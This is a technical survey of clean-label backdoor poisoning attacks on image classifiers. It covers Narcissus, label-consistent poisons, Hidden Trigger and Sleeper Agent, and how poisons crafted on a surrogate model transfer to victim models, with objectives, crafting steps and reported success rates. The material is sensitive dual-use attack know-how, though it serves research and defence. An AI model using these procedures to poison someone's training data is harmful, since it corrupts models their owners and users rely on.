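# How clean-label backdoors optimized on a surrogate model transfer to unseen victim models

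## What a clean-label backdoor is and how its transfer is measured

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker usually alters a small number of training images so that the trained classifier behaves normally on ordinary images but gives an answer chosen in advance (the target class) whenever a certain pattern (the trigger) appears in the input. In a clean-label backdoor, every altered image keeps a label that looks correct to a person. For example, an altered picture of a bird still looks like a bird and is still labeled "bird". Several such attacks use a surrogate model, which the attacker trains privately, to compute either the alterations or the trigger. The model under attack, called the victim model, is trained later, belongs to someone else, and often has a different architecture (arrangement of layers). It is not obvious that a result computed on one network should carry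 over to another, and the measured extent of transfer depends a good deal on how transfer is defined.

### One attack from start to finish

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 small training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) chose "bird" as the target class and trained a surrogate to compute a faint pattern covering the whole image. They made 25 poisons by adding this pattern to bird images without changing the labels. A victim model trained normally on all 50,000 images reached about 95% accuracy on ordinary test images, much as it would have without the poisons. At test time, the attacker adds a stronger copy of the pattern to an image of, for example, a truck, and the model classifies it as a bird. This worked on 97% of the test images from the other nine classes.

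The trigger here is optimized because it comes from gradient steps on a surrogate. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) groups Narcissus with COMBAT, a later attack that uses a surrogate to train a trigger generator. A fixed trigger, classically a small black-and-white square in a corner, requires no such computation. Attacks with fixed triggers can still use a surrogate, however. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) used one to distort the target-class images before stamping a fixed pattern on them. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) used one to guide faint changes to the training images. Its poisons do not contain the trigger, a colorful patch that first appears at test time.

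In all this work, the attacker can alter some of the training data but does not control the training process. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call this partial control, as opposed to full control, where the attacker trains the model. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition dataset to which many users contribute their own photographs. A malicious user can alter one person's photographs but not the rest, and may not even know who else is in the dataset. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, still assume that the attacker can modify a limited set of training images but not the victim's architecture or optimization.

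"Clean-label" has two definitions. For Guo and colleagues, it means that the legitimate trainer, not the attacker, assigns the labels. For Turner and colleagues, it means that each poison looks correctly labeled to a human. The two definitions normally agree, because an honest annotator will call a recognizable bird a bird, but they differ when the image is heavily altered. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reproduced several poisoning attacks that their inventors had described as clean-label, and one of them made a cat unrecognizable.

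The perturbation bound caps the change to any pixel value. A color pixel holds three values between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Under a common bound of 16/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136, a shift of at most about 6% of the full range. The bound does not limit how many values change, so all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change at once. Some papers use a different kind of bound. Turner and colleagues, for example, limited the overall (Euclidean) size of the distortion to 300, which is roughly 5 levels per value if the change is spread evenly but permits much larger shifts in a few places. A bound on the poisons does not necessarily apply to the trigger. In *Sleeper Agent*, the poisons stay within 16/255, but the patch used at test time is plainly visible.

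### Why correct labels make the task harder

In a dirty-label attack, the wrong label is much of what makes the model learn the trigger. Suppose the attacker stamps a trigger on a picture of a truck and labels it "bird". Nothing in the picture except the trigger supports that label. The model can fit the example by memorizing this particular truck, but every poisoned picture carries the same trigger, so associating the trigger with "bird" fits all of them at once.

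When the trigger is added to a correctly labeled photo of a bird, the beak, the wings and the sky behind them already account for the label, so a model can classify the photo correctly while ignoring the trigger. Turner and colleagues connect this to gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights mostly in response to examples the model currently handles badly. An easy, correctly labeled bird soon has little effect on the weights. When they restricted a standard patch attack to images of the target class, the attack passed a 50% success rate for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, even with a quarter of the class poisoned.

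Clean-label attacks poison only the target class, which, according to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), is meant to create a strong correlation between that class and the trigger. Poisoning more images could strengthen the correlation, but Turner and colleagues found that when every image of a class was poisoned, the model relied on the trigger alone and misclassified the whole class once the trigger was absent. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues report accuracy on clean target-class images separately from overall accuracy, where damage to one class out of ten or a hundred can easily go unnoticed.

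### Counting successes and counting poisons

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that the victim assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right],$$

where *f* is the trained model, *T* adds the trigger to the input *x*, *y* is the true class and *t* the target class. The condition on the right matters more than it may seem to. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are birds, and a good classifier calls nearly all of them "bird" with or without a trigger. If they counted, a trigger with no effect whatever would score close to 10%. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give a formula without the exclusion, so it is worth checking which version an author has used.

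The clean-model success rate is the same share measured on a model trained without any poisons. It serves as a control because a backdoor should come from the poisons, but an optimized trigger may also act as a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that changes an already trained model's predictions on many inputs without any poisoning. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the aim as a trigger that is "input- and model-agnostic", meaning it works on any input to any model that has trained on the poisons.

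The poison rate also comes in two versions. Guo and colleagues define one ratio for the whole training set and another for each class:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{poisons}}{\text{all training images}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\text{poisons in the class}}{\text{all training images in the class}}.$$

For the 25 birds, α is 25/50,000, or 0.05%, and β is 25/5,000, or 0.5%. Both figures are correct, and they differ by a factor of ten because there are ten equal classes. With more classes the gap widens. Zeng and colleagues used the same whole-set rate of 0.05% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. There it amounts to 50 images out of a class of 500, or 10% of the class. The settings that Yang and colleagues chose for their main experiments show how far apart the two numbers can drift:

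| Dataset | Training images | In the target class | Poisons | Share of whole set | Share of target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 162,770 | 46,088 | 20 | 0.012% | 0.043% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 129,395 | 1,300 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% |

An attacker who can scatter images across a large dataset may care mostly about the first percentage. But in the last row, the attacker needs to control two of every five images in the target class, which is a large share even if the whole-set percentage is small. From here on, "poison rate" means the poisoned share of the whole training set unless the text names the target class.

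### Three things that can transfer

The smallest change between surrogate and victim is a new random initialization. Two training runs of the same architecture on the same data start from different random weights and end with different ones. When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker has to make the poisons before its final weights exist, so every attack on such a victim has to work despite at least this difference. Souri and colleagues call this setting, in which the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, gray-box. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, their attack succeeded 85% of the time on ResNet-18, a common image network, 73% on MobileNetV2, and 75% on VGG11.

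Transfer to a different architecture is a harder test. In this black-box setting, the attacker knows neither the victim's weights nor its architecture. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the poisons from three earlier attacks (one backdoor, and two that target a single test image without a trigger) on architectures other than the one used to craft them. Success rates fell below 20% for all three. Zeng and colleagues tested nine surrogate-victim pairs and found success rates between 82% and 100%. Transfer across architectures evidently varies by attack, so it has to be checked for each one.

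The victim may also train on data that the attacker never saw. Turner and colleagues tried a surrogate trained on CINIC-10, a different dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The attack was weaker but still clearly beat the naive version with correct labels. Their surrogate also had a different architecture from the victim, so the result does not separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. Zeng and colleagues used out-of-distribution data, which belongs to the same general task but shares no classes with the victim's training set. To attack CIFAR-10, they trained their surrogate first on Tiny-ImageNet and then briefly on real CIFAR-10 birds, so only the other nine classes were unseen.

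Papers use different names for these settings. When the surrogate shares only its architecture with the victim, Yang and colleagues call the setting white-box, while Souri and colleagues would call it gray-box.

Transfer learning, which is unrelated to the transfer of an attack, means adapting a network trained on one dataset to another. The victim either fine-tunes all the weights or freezes most of them and trains only a final layer. If the attacker knows the pretrained network and the victim freezes it, the attacker can use the victim's own feature extractor as the surrogate, so the attack depends very little on transfer between models. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) treats fine-tuning and training from scratch as separate scenarios for backdoor attacks, alongside the original scenario in which the user outsources all training to an untrusted party.

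Attack success can be much lower on victims trained from scratch than on a frozen network known to the attacker. Schwarzschild and colleagues reran the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack, originally tested on such a frozen network, and got a 69% success rate under roughly the original conditions. On their own benchmark, with victims trained from scratch, the rate was under 3%. The benchmark also halved the perturbation bound and used a smaller patch, so the drop cannot be attributed to the training mode alone. They also found that the earlier "transfer learning" experiments had used overlapping data for pretraining and fine-tuning, which a real user would be unlikely to do. Recent work still has a milder form of this problem. Yang and colleagues report success rates of 79% to 85% on three fine-tuned ImageNet networks, but state that the pretraining data had included the same classes.

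### When two success rates are comparable

Zeng and colleagues report a 97.36% attack success rate for Narcissus on CIFAR-10, while Yang and colleagues report 0.53%. Both teams used ResNet-18 as surrogate and victim, but their other settings were quite different. Zeng and colleagues used 25 poisons, a bound of 16/255, "bird" as the target class, and a trigger three times as strong at test time as in training. Yang and colleagues used 20 poisons, a bound of 10/255, "airplane" as the target class, and, for the 0.53% figure, a trigger no stronger at test time than in training.

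Other experiments give some idea of what each setting is worth.

- **Poison rate.** In *Sleeper Agent*, going from 50 poisons to 500 raised the success rate from 25% to 85%.
- **Perturbation bound.** Narcissus itself dropped to about 31% when Zeng and colleagues tightened the bound to 2/255 and kept the poison rate at 0.05%.
- **Amplification**, the use of a stronger trigger at test time than in training. Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 images with their own pattern at 4/255. The trigger succeeded 37% of the time at that strength and 96% of the time at 10/255, with no change to the poisons.
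- **Source class.** Souri and colleagues count only triggered images from a single source class, whereas Zeng and colleagues count images from all nine non-target classes. An 85% in the first sense is a narrower achievement than an 85% in the second.
- **Target class.** With 75 poisons, the attack of Turner and colleagues passed 50% on half of the CIFAR-10 classes and fell short on the rest. Yang and colleagues saw much less spread with their pattern, from 90% to 97% across the ten.

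Matching these five is necessary but may not be enough. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poison rate at 1% and varied the dataset size, success rates changed with no consistent trend, so tests at the same poison rate are not necessarily comparable. The victim's training routine also matters. Turner and colleagues found that random crops and flips, which most people routinely apply to training images, made a patch in one corner almost useless.

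The difference between the two Narcissus figures is still puzzling. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues gave each attack its published settings and 500 poisons, and Narcissus reached only 50.1%. A smaller budget cannot explain that result, because 500 is twenty times the number of poisons in the original experiment. The target class or some detail of how they rebuilt the trigger might explain it, but Yang and colleagues do not isolate the cause.

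## Poisons built from the surrogate's features

Two early attacks, the label-consistent attack and the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack, let the attacker choose any trigger, such as a small square of random colors, and use a surrogate only to prepare the poisons. Both manipulate features, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute from an image and that its last layer turns into a class. The label-consistent attack weakens the features that normally identify the target class, which pushes the victim model to learn the trigger. The Hidden Trigger attack gives a normal-looking image the features of a triggered one.

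### Making the natural features harder to learn

A correctly labeled bird is easy to classify without the trigger, so Turner and colleagues made the bird harder. The attacker takes a trained surrogate with weights θ and searches near the original image *x* for the version on which the surrogate does worst:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta).$$

Here *y* is the true label, ε limits the size of the change, and the loss 𝓛 grows as the surrogate assigns less probability to *y*. The search takes 100 small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. The attacker then stamps the trigger on the result and keeps the label "bird".

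The steps before stamping are the standard way to make an adversarial example, an image altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. Unusually, the image then goes into a training set, where it has to be difficult for a model that does not exist yet. Turner and colleagues relied on earlier findings that adversarial examples often fool models other than the one used to make them. They used an adversarially trained surrogate, one whose training had included such images, because perturbations computed on such a model are more likely to look like features of a real class.

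To check the mechanism, they tracked the victim's loss on 300 poisoned automobile images during training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training, even though the finished model classified ordinary test images well. The victim was evidently relying on the trigger for these images.

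Making an image hard to classify is not enough to make it an effective poison. When Turner and colleagues added random noise to the poisons instead of adversarial perturbations, a little noise helped the attack but a lot hurt it. Their explanation is that a very noisy image has so little content left that the model can fit its label with only a weak association between trigger and label. At test time, that association is too weak to override the features of a clear truck. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the victim can fit the label only by associating it with the trigger strongly enough to override them. The same hypothesis would explain why adversarial perturbations worked better than the team's other method, which used an image generator to blend each target-class image toward another class and tended to produce blurry pictures.

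Turner and colleagues also tested a much fainter trigger, which shifted pixel values by 16 levels instead of replacing them with black and white. They repeated it in all four corners so that random crops and flips could not remove it. The attack still worked with at least 300 poisons, or 6% of the target class. When the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, using the full-strength version at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Crops and flips made the four-corner attack stronger, perhaps because they made the rest of the learning problem harder.

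### How well the perturbations carry over

The perturbations only help if the victim also finds the images hard. A small test of this appears in a paper that proposes a different attack, by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*. They computed label-consistent poisons for CIFAR-10 on VGG-16, an image network without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, and poisoned 8% of the training set, which is 4,000 of the 5,000 images in the target class. They then trained two victims on the data:

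| Victim | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (same as surrogate) | 91.55% | 86.99% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.70% | 65.78% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the 21-point gap to adversarial perturbations being model-dependent. That is plausible, but they made no poisons with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, so ResNet-18 may be less susceptible to this trigger whichever surrogate the attacker uses. About three quarters of the original success rate remained after the change of architecture.

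Other results also suggest that a mismatch between surrogate and victim weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the attack with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as surrogate, it succeeded in 86% of trials on a narrower ResNet and 80% on ResNet-18 itself, so sharing the surrogate's architecture gave no visible advantage. Turner and colleagues' attack on a ResNet still worked when the CINIC-10 surrogate was a VGG-style network. They chose that architecture because adversarial examples transfer relatively poorly between the two families.

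The victim's random initialization can matter as much as its architecture. Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems*, applied the attack to a model that interprets spoken commands, with a short car horn as the trigger. They call the transfer of perturbations from surrogate to victim a crucial assumption of the attack. Their surrogate and victim shared an architecture and a training recipe but not a random seed. With 1.5% of the eligible utterances poisoned, one run reached a success rate of 99.3%, but ten runs with different seeds averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 percentage points. At 10% poisoned, the average was 93.5% and the standard deviation 4.4 points. Li Xinyuan and colleagues suspect that the perturbations transfer better to some training runs than to others, though a new seed changes many other things too. Zhu and colleagues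 poisoned a far larger share of the class, where results may be steadier, but they don't report the spread across seeds for their two victims.

The attack did much worse on larger images. Zhu and colleagues tried it on 100 ImageNet classes and on photographs of 20 people, with a perturbation bound of 8/255 and 80% of the target class poisoned. For both VGG-16 and ResNet-18, it succeeded less than 1% of the time on ImageNet and about 4.6% of the time on the faces. This may be because the perturbation did little to make the networks depend on a trigger, since they could learn the classes nearly as well from perturbed images as from clean ones. When Zhu and colleagues adversarially perturbed every training image in the ImageNet subset at the same bound, VGG-16's accuracy on clean test images fell only from 86.0% to 83.9%, and ResNet-18's fell from 79.8% to 75.7%. The ImageNet victims in the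 attack experiment also started from weights pretrained on the full dataset, so they already had good features for these classes.

### Hiding the trigger in a feature match

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data altogether. One of their class pairs had slot machines as the source class and Australian terriers as the target class. The attacker first pastes the trigger *p* onto a source image *s*:

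$$\tilde{s} = s \odot (1-m) + p \odot m.$$

The mask *m* equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker then starts from a terrier photograph *t* and looks for a poison *z* that solves

$$\min_z \; \|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - t\|_\infty < \varepsilon,$$

where *f* gives the features at one chosen layer of the surrogate. The constraint keeps every pixel value of *z* close to that of *t*, so *z* still looks like a terrier and has the correct label. At the chosen layer, however, the surrogate represents it much like a slot machine with the trigger on it. The optimization can succeed because small changes to the pixels can cause large changes in a deep network's features, as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* points out.

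Now suppose the victim keeps *f* frozen and trains only a final layer to separate the two classes. That layer computes a score *w* · *f*(*x*) + *b* and answers "terrier" when the score is positive. Training pushes the poison's score above zero, because its label is "terrier". If the features of *z* and *s̃* are a distance *d* apart, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$w \cdot f(\tilde{s}) + b \;\ge\; w \cdot f(z) + b - \|w\|\,d.$$

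The triggered slot machine is therefore also classified as a terrier whenever the poison's score exceeds ‖*w*‖*d*. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) gives the same condition in words for an earlier attack called feature collision, which uses no trigger and matches a poison to one test image. The attack succeeds if the feature distance between the two is smaller than the poison's margin, which is its distance from the decision boundary.

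A poison matched to one triggered image might work only for that image, with the patch in that exact place. Saha and colleagues wanted the trigger to work on new source images and in any position, so they optimized a batch of 100 poisons together:

1. Start with 100 target-class images as the initial poisons.
2. Draw 100 source images at random and paste the trigger onto each at a random position.
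3. Go through the poisons one by one, pairing each with the triggered image closest to it in feature space among those still unpaired.
4. Move every poison one gradient step toward the features of its partner, and bring its pixels back within the bound.
5. Return to step 2 with a new random draw, for 5,000 rounds in all.

The one-to-one pairing prevents the whole batch from converging on a few triggered images that happen to be nearby. Random draws take care of the averaging. For a single poison, the procedure would approximately minimize the expected distance over source images and patch positions,

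$$\mathbb{E}_{s,m}\,\|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2.$$

With a batch, pairing by distance also lets different poisons cover different parts of the spread of triggered images.

The main test used AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), which scan the image for local patterns, and then three fully connected layers (fc6, fc7 and fc8). Saha and colleagues matched features at fc7 with a bound of 16/255. For each of ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, they added 100 poisons to 800 clean target-class images and trained a classifier to tell this set from 800 source-class images. The poisons made up 11% of the target class and 5.9% of the whole training set. The victim was the same AlexNet with every layer frozen except fc8. The trigger covered less than 2% of the image.

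A classifier trained without poisons correctly identified 98.7% of triggered source images, while the poisoned classifier identified only 43.7%. With only two classes, every error counts as a success for the attacker, so the attack succeeded 56.3% of the time on the poisoned classifier and 1.3% of the time on the clean one. The patch alone therefore had almost no effect. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.3% to 98.2%. Results varied widely around the average, with a reported spread of 15 points.

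With more classes, the attack's success rate depended on how many of them the attacker wanted to affect. Saha and colleagues trained a 20-class classifier with 400 poisons and achieved a 69.3% success rate on a single source class. When any of the other 19 classes could be the source, the rate was 30.7%, compared with 5% by chance. A small set of poisons probably cannot represent triggered images from 19 classes. In a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier, 400 poisons gave a 36% success rate on a single source class.

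In the original results, hand-picking the class pairs made almost no difference. Accuracy on triggered source images was 43.7% for random pairs, 42.8% for hand-picked pairs and 41.9% for pairs of dog breeds. These figures do not support the later claim by Souri and colleagues that the attack works only on hand-selected class pairs. Their other criticism, that the victim's feature extractor must be fixed and known to the attacker, is much better founded, because the surrogate in the main test was the victim's own feature extractor.

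Saha and colleagues expected the attack to weaken when the victim retrained more layers. To test this, they matched features at conv5 and then trained new weights either for fc8 alone or for all three fully connected layers:

| Layers trained by the victim | Accuracy on triggered source images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| fc8 | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| fc6, fc7 and fc8 | 64.6% | 35.4% |

In both cases conv5 and every layer below it stayed frozen, so the poisons matched the triggered images equally closely at that layer. The match is never perfect, though, and three newly trained layers have more freedom than one to use the remaining differences. The test therefore shows a loss of about 14 points even when the matched features stay the same. It does not cover a victim that retrains its convolutional layers, which would change those features too.

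### Victims trained from scratch

Two teams tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 victims trained from random weights, with 500 poisons, or 1% of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues used a bound of 8/255 and ran 100 trials per network. Souri and colleagues used 16/255 and tested each victim on 1,000 triggered source images. The success rates were:

| Test | Victim | Label-consistent | Hidden Trigger |
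|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0% | 0% |
| | MobileNetV2 | 1% | 4% |
| | VGG11 | 2% | 1% |
| Souri and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 2.78% | 3.50% |
| | MobileNetV2 | 3.50% | 3.76% |
| | VGG11 | 4.70% | 5.02% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues give 2.7% as the average for the Hidden Trigger attack, although their three figures average 1.7%. Souri and colleagues' gradient-matching attack averaged 80% under the same conditions as the lower half of the table, so backdoors were possible with this number of poisons.

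The label-consistent attack worked when Turner and colleagues trained their victims from scratch, so the later near-zero results do not show that a surrogate is useless against such victims. Both later teams changed the attack by applying the perturbation bound to the patch too, which turned a black-and-white square into a faint tint. The training routine matters at least as much. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the attack successfully with a patch in one corner, but its success rate fell from 86% to 1% when they added input normalization with random crops and flips. Surrogate mismatch probably does not explain the failures in their benchmark, because the attacker had access to a ResNet-18 and the attack succeeded least often on ResNet-18 victims. The four-corner trigger that Turner and colleagues designed for augmented training might have done better.

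The Hidden Trigger attack depends more on transfer than label-consistent attacks do, because its poisons do not contain the trigger and only the feature match connects them to it. A label-consistent poison contains the trigger, so the victim can learn it even if the perturbation transfers poorly. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that Hidden Trigger's success rate fell from 69% on the known network, an AlexNet variant, to 2% when they tried the same poisons on ResNet-18, even though they did not train the victim from scratch. Some of that drop may be due to ResNet-18 itself, because the rate was only 18% when they replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18 in the original white-box design.

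A victim trained from scratch learns its own feature function, *g*. The attacker has made *z* close to *t* in pixels and *f*(*z*) close to *f*(*s̃*), but neither condition limits the distance between *g*(*z*) and *g*(*s̃*). *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* points out that a small distance in one feature extractor does not guarantee a small distance in another. The pixels, however, are the same for every network. To the new victim, *z* is most likely a slightly noisy terrier with the label "terrier", and learning to classify it teaches the victim nothing about slot machines or patches.

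Even when the victim starts from the surrogate's exact weights, training tends to undo the feature match between the poison and the target image. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) examined a single feature-collision poison in a network that retrained all its layers. Retraining changed the early layers until the deep layers again placed the poison with other images of its own class. This happens because the poison is correctly labeled, and gradient descent favors features that group images with the same label, whereas the attacker needs the poison to stay close to an image from a different class. The paper calls these objectives "mutually opposed". When only the last layer is trainable, the poison's features stay fixed, so training shifts the decision boundary instead, as the attacker intends.

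*MetaPoison* (2020) tested whether feature-collision poisons could make networks trained from scratch classify particular bird images as dogs. The success rate was 0% for every number of poisons tried. These poisons targeted individual images and had no trigger, but they relied on the same kind of feature match as the Hidden Trigger attack.

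## Poisons built by matching gradients

Poisons that match features inside a surrogate have little effect on a victim trained from scratch, because the victim learns its own features. Sleeper Agent, which Souri and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, matches weight updates instead. The attacker alters correctly labeled images so that the updates they cause during training resemble those that would train the backdoor into the model. The trigger is a small colorful patch chosen in advance, and none of the poisoned images contains it.

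### A problem with a training run inside it

Let trucks be the source class and birds the target class. The attacker wants small changes δ to some bird images such that a model trained on the altered dataset will call a truck with the patch a bird. Souri and colleagues write this as one minimization nested inside another:

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_s}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x+p;\theta(\delta)),\,y_t)\big]$$

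$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i).$$

The lower line is ordinary training, which fits the weights θ(δ) to the *N* training images, altered or not, and their correct labels. The upper line is the attacker's aim, a low loss on the target label *y*ₜ when the trained network *F* is given source-class images *x* carrying the patch *p*. The set 𝒞 allows changes to only *M* of the images and keeps the change to each pixel within the perturbation bound.

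To improve δ directly, the attacker would have to know how changing one pixel of one bird image affects the victim's final weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the victim reaches those weights after about 31,000 updates, each of which depends on the one before. Computing the exact derivative would require differentiating through all of them, which is intractable for a deep network. The result would also apply only to the training run it was computed on, which isn't the victim's.

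MetaPoison, an earlier attack on single test images, approximated the derivative by simulating only a couple of updates ahead and averaging over 24 networks at different stages of training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Witches' Brew* that crafting one set of poisons this way takes roughly 8,900 epochs, or full passes through the training data.

### Matching the direction of an update

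Geiping and colleagues found an approximation that needs much less computation, also for single test images. A truck with the patch and the label "bird" would produce a gradient that pushes the network toward the backdoor. A clean-label attacker cannot insert that mislabeled image, but can look for small changes to real bird images that produce a similar gradient. If the two gradients matched at all the weights the victim passes through, training on the bird images would also teach the backdoor.

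Gradients vary greatly in size over the course of training, so Geiping and colleagues match only their direction. Souri and colleagues adapted the objective to a trigger:

$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{train}}\|\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|},$$

$$g_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i), \qquad g_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{x} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(F(x+p;\theta),y_t).$$

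Here *g*_train is the average loss gradient over the *M* poisons with their correct labels, and *g*_adv is the average loss gradient over *K* patched source-class images with the target label. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The attacker computes both gradients on a trained surrogate with fixed weights and adjusts the poisons' pixels to make 𝒜 small. The gradients are taken over the weights of every layer, whereas the Hidden Trigger attack compares the output of only one layer.

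A network with only two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose the attacker's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and unaltered birds give a gradient of (1, −1). Then

$$\cos = \frac{3\cdot 1 + 4\cdot(-1)}{5\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.14, \qquad \mathcal{A} \approx 1.14.$$

A training step of size 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.1, 0.1) and raises the attacker's loss by about 3(−0.1) + 4(0.1) = 0.1. Learning from clean birds therefore makes the backdoor slightly less likely. If small pixel changes turn the birds' gradient into (0.8, 0.6), the cosine rises to (2.4 + 2.4)/5 = 0.96, 𝒜 falls to 0.04, and a step of the same size lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.48.

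A real victim averages the poisons with many clean images. Take a batch of 100 with one poison, and let the other 99 images, which the network already fits well, have an average gradient of (0.01, −0.01). The batch gradient is

$$0.99\,(0.01,\,-0.01) + 0.01\,(0.8,\,0.6) = (0.0179,\,-0.0039).$$

The batch gradient's dot product with the attacker's gradient, (3, 4), is about +0.038, so the step still lowers the attacker's loss. If the poison's gradient were ten times smaller, (0.08, 0.06), its cosine with the attacker's gradient would still be 0.96. But the other examples in the batch would outweigh it. The batch gradient would be (0.0107, −0.0093), with a dot product of about −0.005, and the step would make the backdoor less likely.

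The cosine objective ignores the size of the gradients. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025), which attacks image search systems that reduce each picture to a short binary code, makes the same criticism and adds a second loss term to account for gradient size. Geiping and colleagues had already found that minimizing the squared distance between the gradients worked better on small, thin networks, though the cosine was very effective on the standard ones.

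### Why the alignment has to last

The two-weight example covers a single step. For a whole training run, Geiping and colleagues adapt a classical result about gradient descent. Let *g* be the victim's full training gradient, φ its angle to the attacker's gradient, and α the step size. If the gradient of the attacker's loss changes at a rate of at most κ as the weights move, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\alpha g) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g\|\cos\varphi + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\alpha^2\|g\|^2.$$

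When cos φ is positive and the step is small enough, the middle term outweighs the last one and the attacker's loss falls. If cos φ eventually stays above some fixed positive value, training approaches weights at which the attacker's loss is locally flat, though the loss could in principle still be high there.

Geiping and colleagues call the lasting alignment their strongest assumption. The attacker aligns only the poisons' gradients, and only at the surrogate's weights, but the result requires the full training gradient to be aligned at whatever weights the victim reaches. Transfer depends on how much of the alignment remains after that change. With no perturbation bound, each poison could be an exact copy of a patched truck labeled "bird", and the gradients would agree in every network. Under a tight bound, the poison is still an image of a bird, and the alignment presumably depends more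 on details of the surrogate.

For the single-image attack, Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment between the attacker's gradient and each batch's gradient as a ResNet-18 trained. The alignment was positive early in training with or without poisons, but later it stayed positive only in the poisoned model.

### What a trigger required

The single-image attack often failed when it had more than one target image, but a backdoor has to work on nearly any image of the source class. Souri and colleagues made two main additions to the attack.

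The first concerns which images to poison. The attacker picks the birds with the largest gradients on the surrogate rather than choosing at random. As the batch example suggests, these have more influence on the weights. The model usually classifies them without much confidence, so the attacker is finding images that are already hard to classify, whereas Turner and colleagues had to alter images to make them hard.

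The second is to retrain the surrogate during crafting. The victim trains on the poisons throughout, so its weights will differ from those of a surrogate trained only on clean data, and poisons crafted only on that surrogate can overfit to its weights. The attacker therefore pauses crafting at intervals, retrains the surrogate on the current poisoned dataset, and continues with the new weights. The main CIFAR-10 experiments used four rounds.

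Souri and colleagues measured each addition on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, a bound of 16/255, and ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim:

| Crafting procedure | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the bottom-right corner | 19.25% |
| Patch in random positions | 33.95% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% |
| Random positions and image selection | 63.49% |
| Random positions, retraining and image selection | 85.27% |

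Retraining alone added about 25 points and selection alone about 30. Together they added 51, nearly the sum, so they seem to fix different weaknesses. The standard errors, about 5 or 6 points, are too large to tell which matters more. Doubling the retraining to eight rounds barely helped, giving 86.48%.

The attacker can also match gradients on several surrogates at once. Without retraining, using four ResNet-18s with different initializations raised the success rate from 63.49% to 74.81%. With four rounds of retraining, the rate rose only from 85.27% to 88.45%, which is within the error. Retraining and using several surrogates both expose the poisons to more than one set of weights, which may be why extra surrogates add little when the attacker already retrains.

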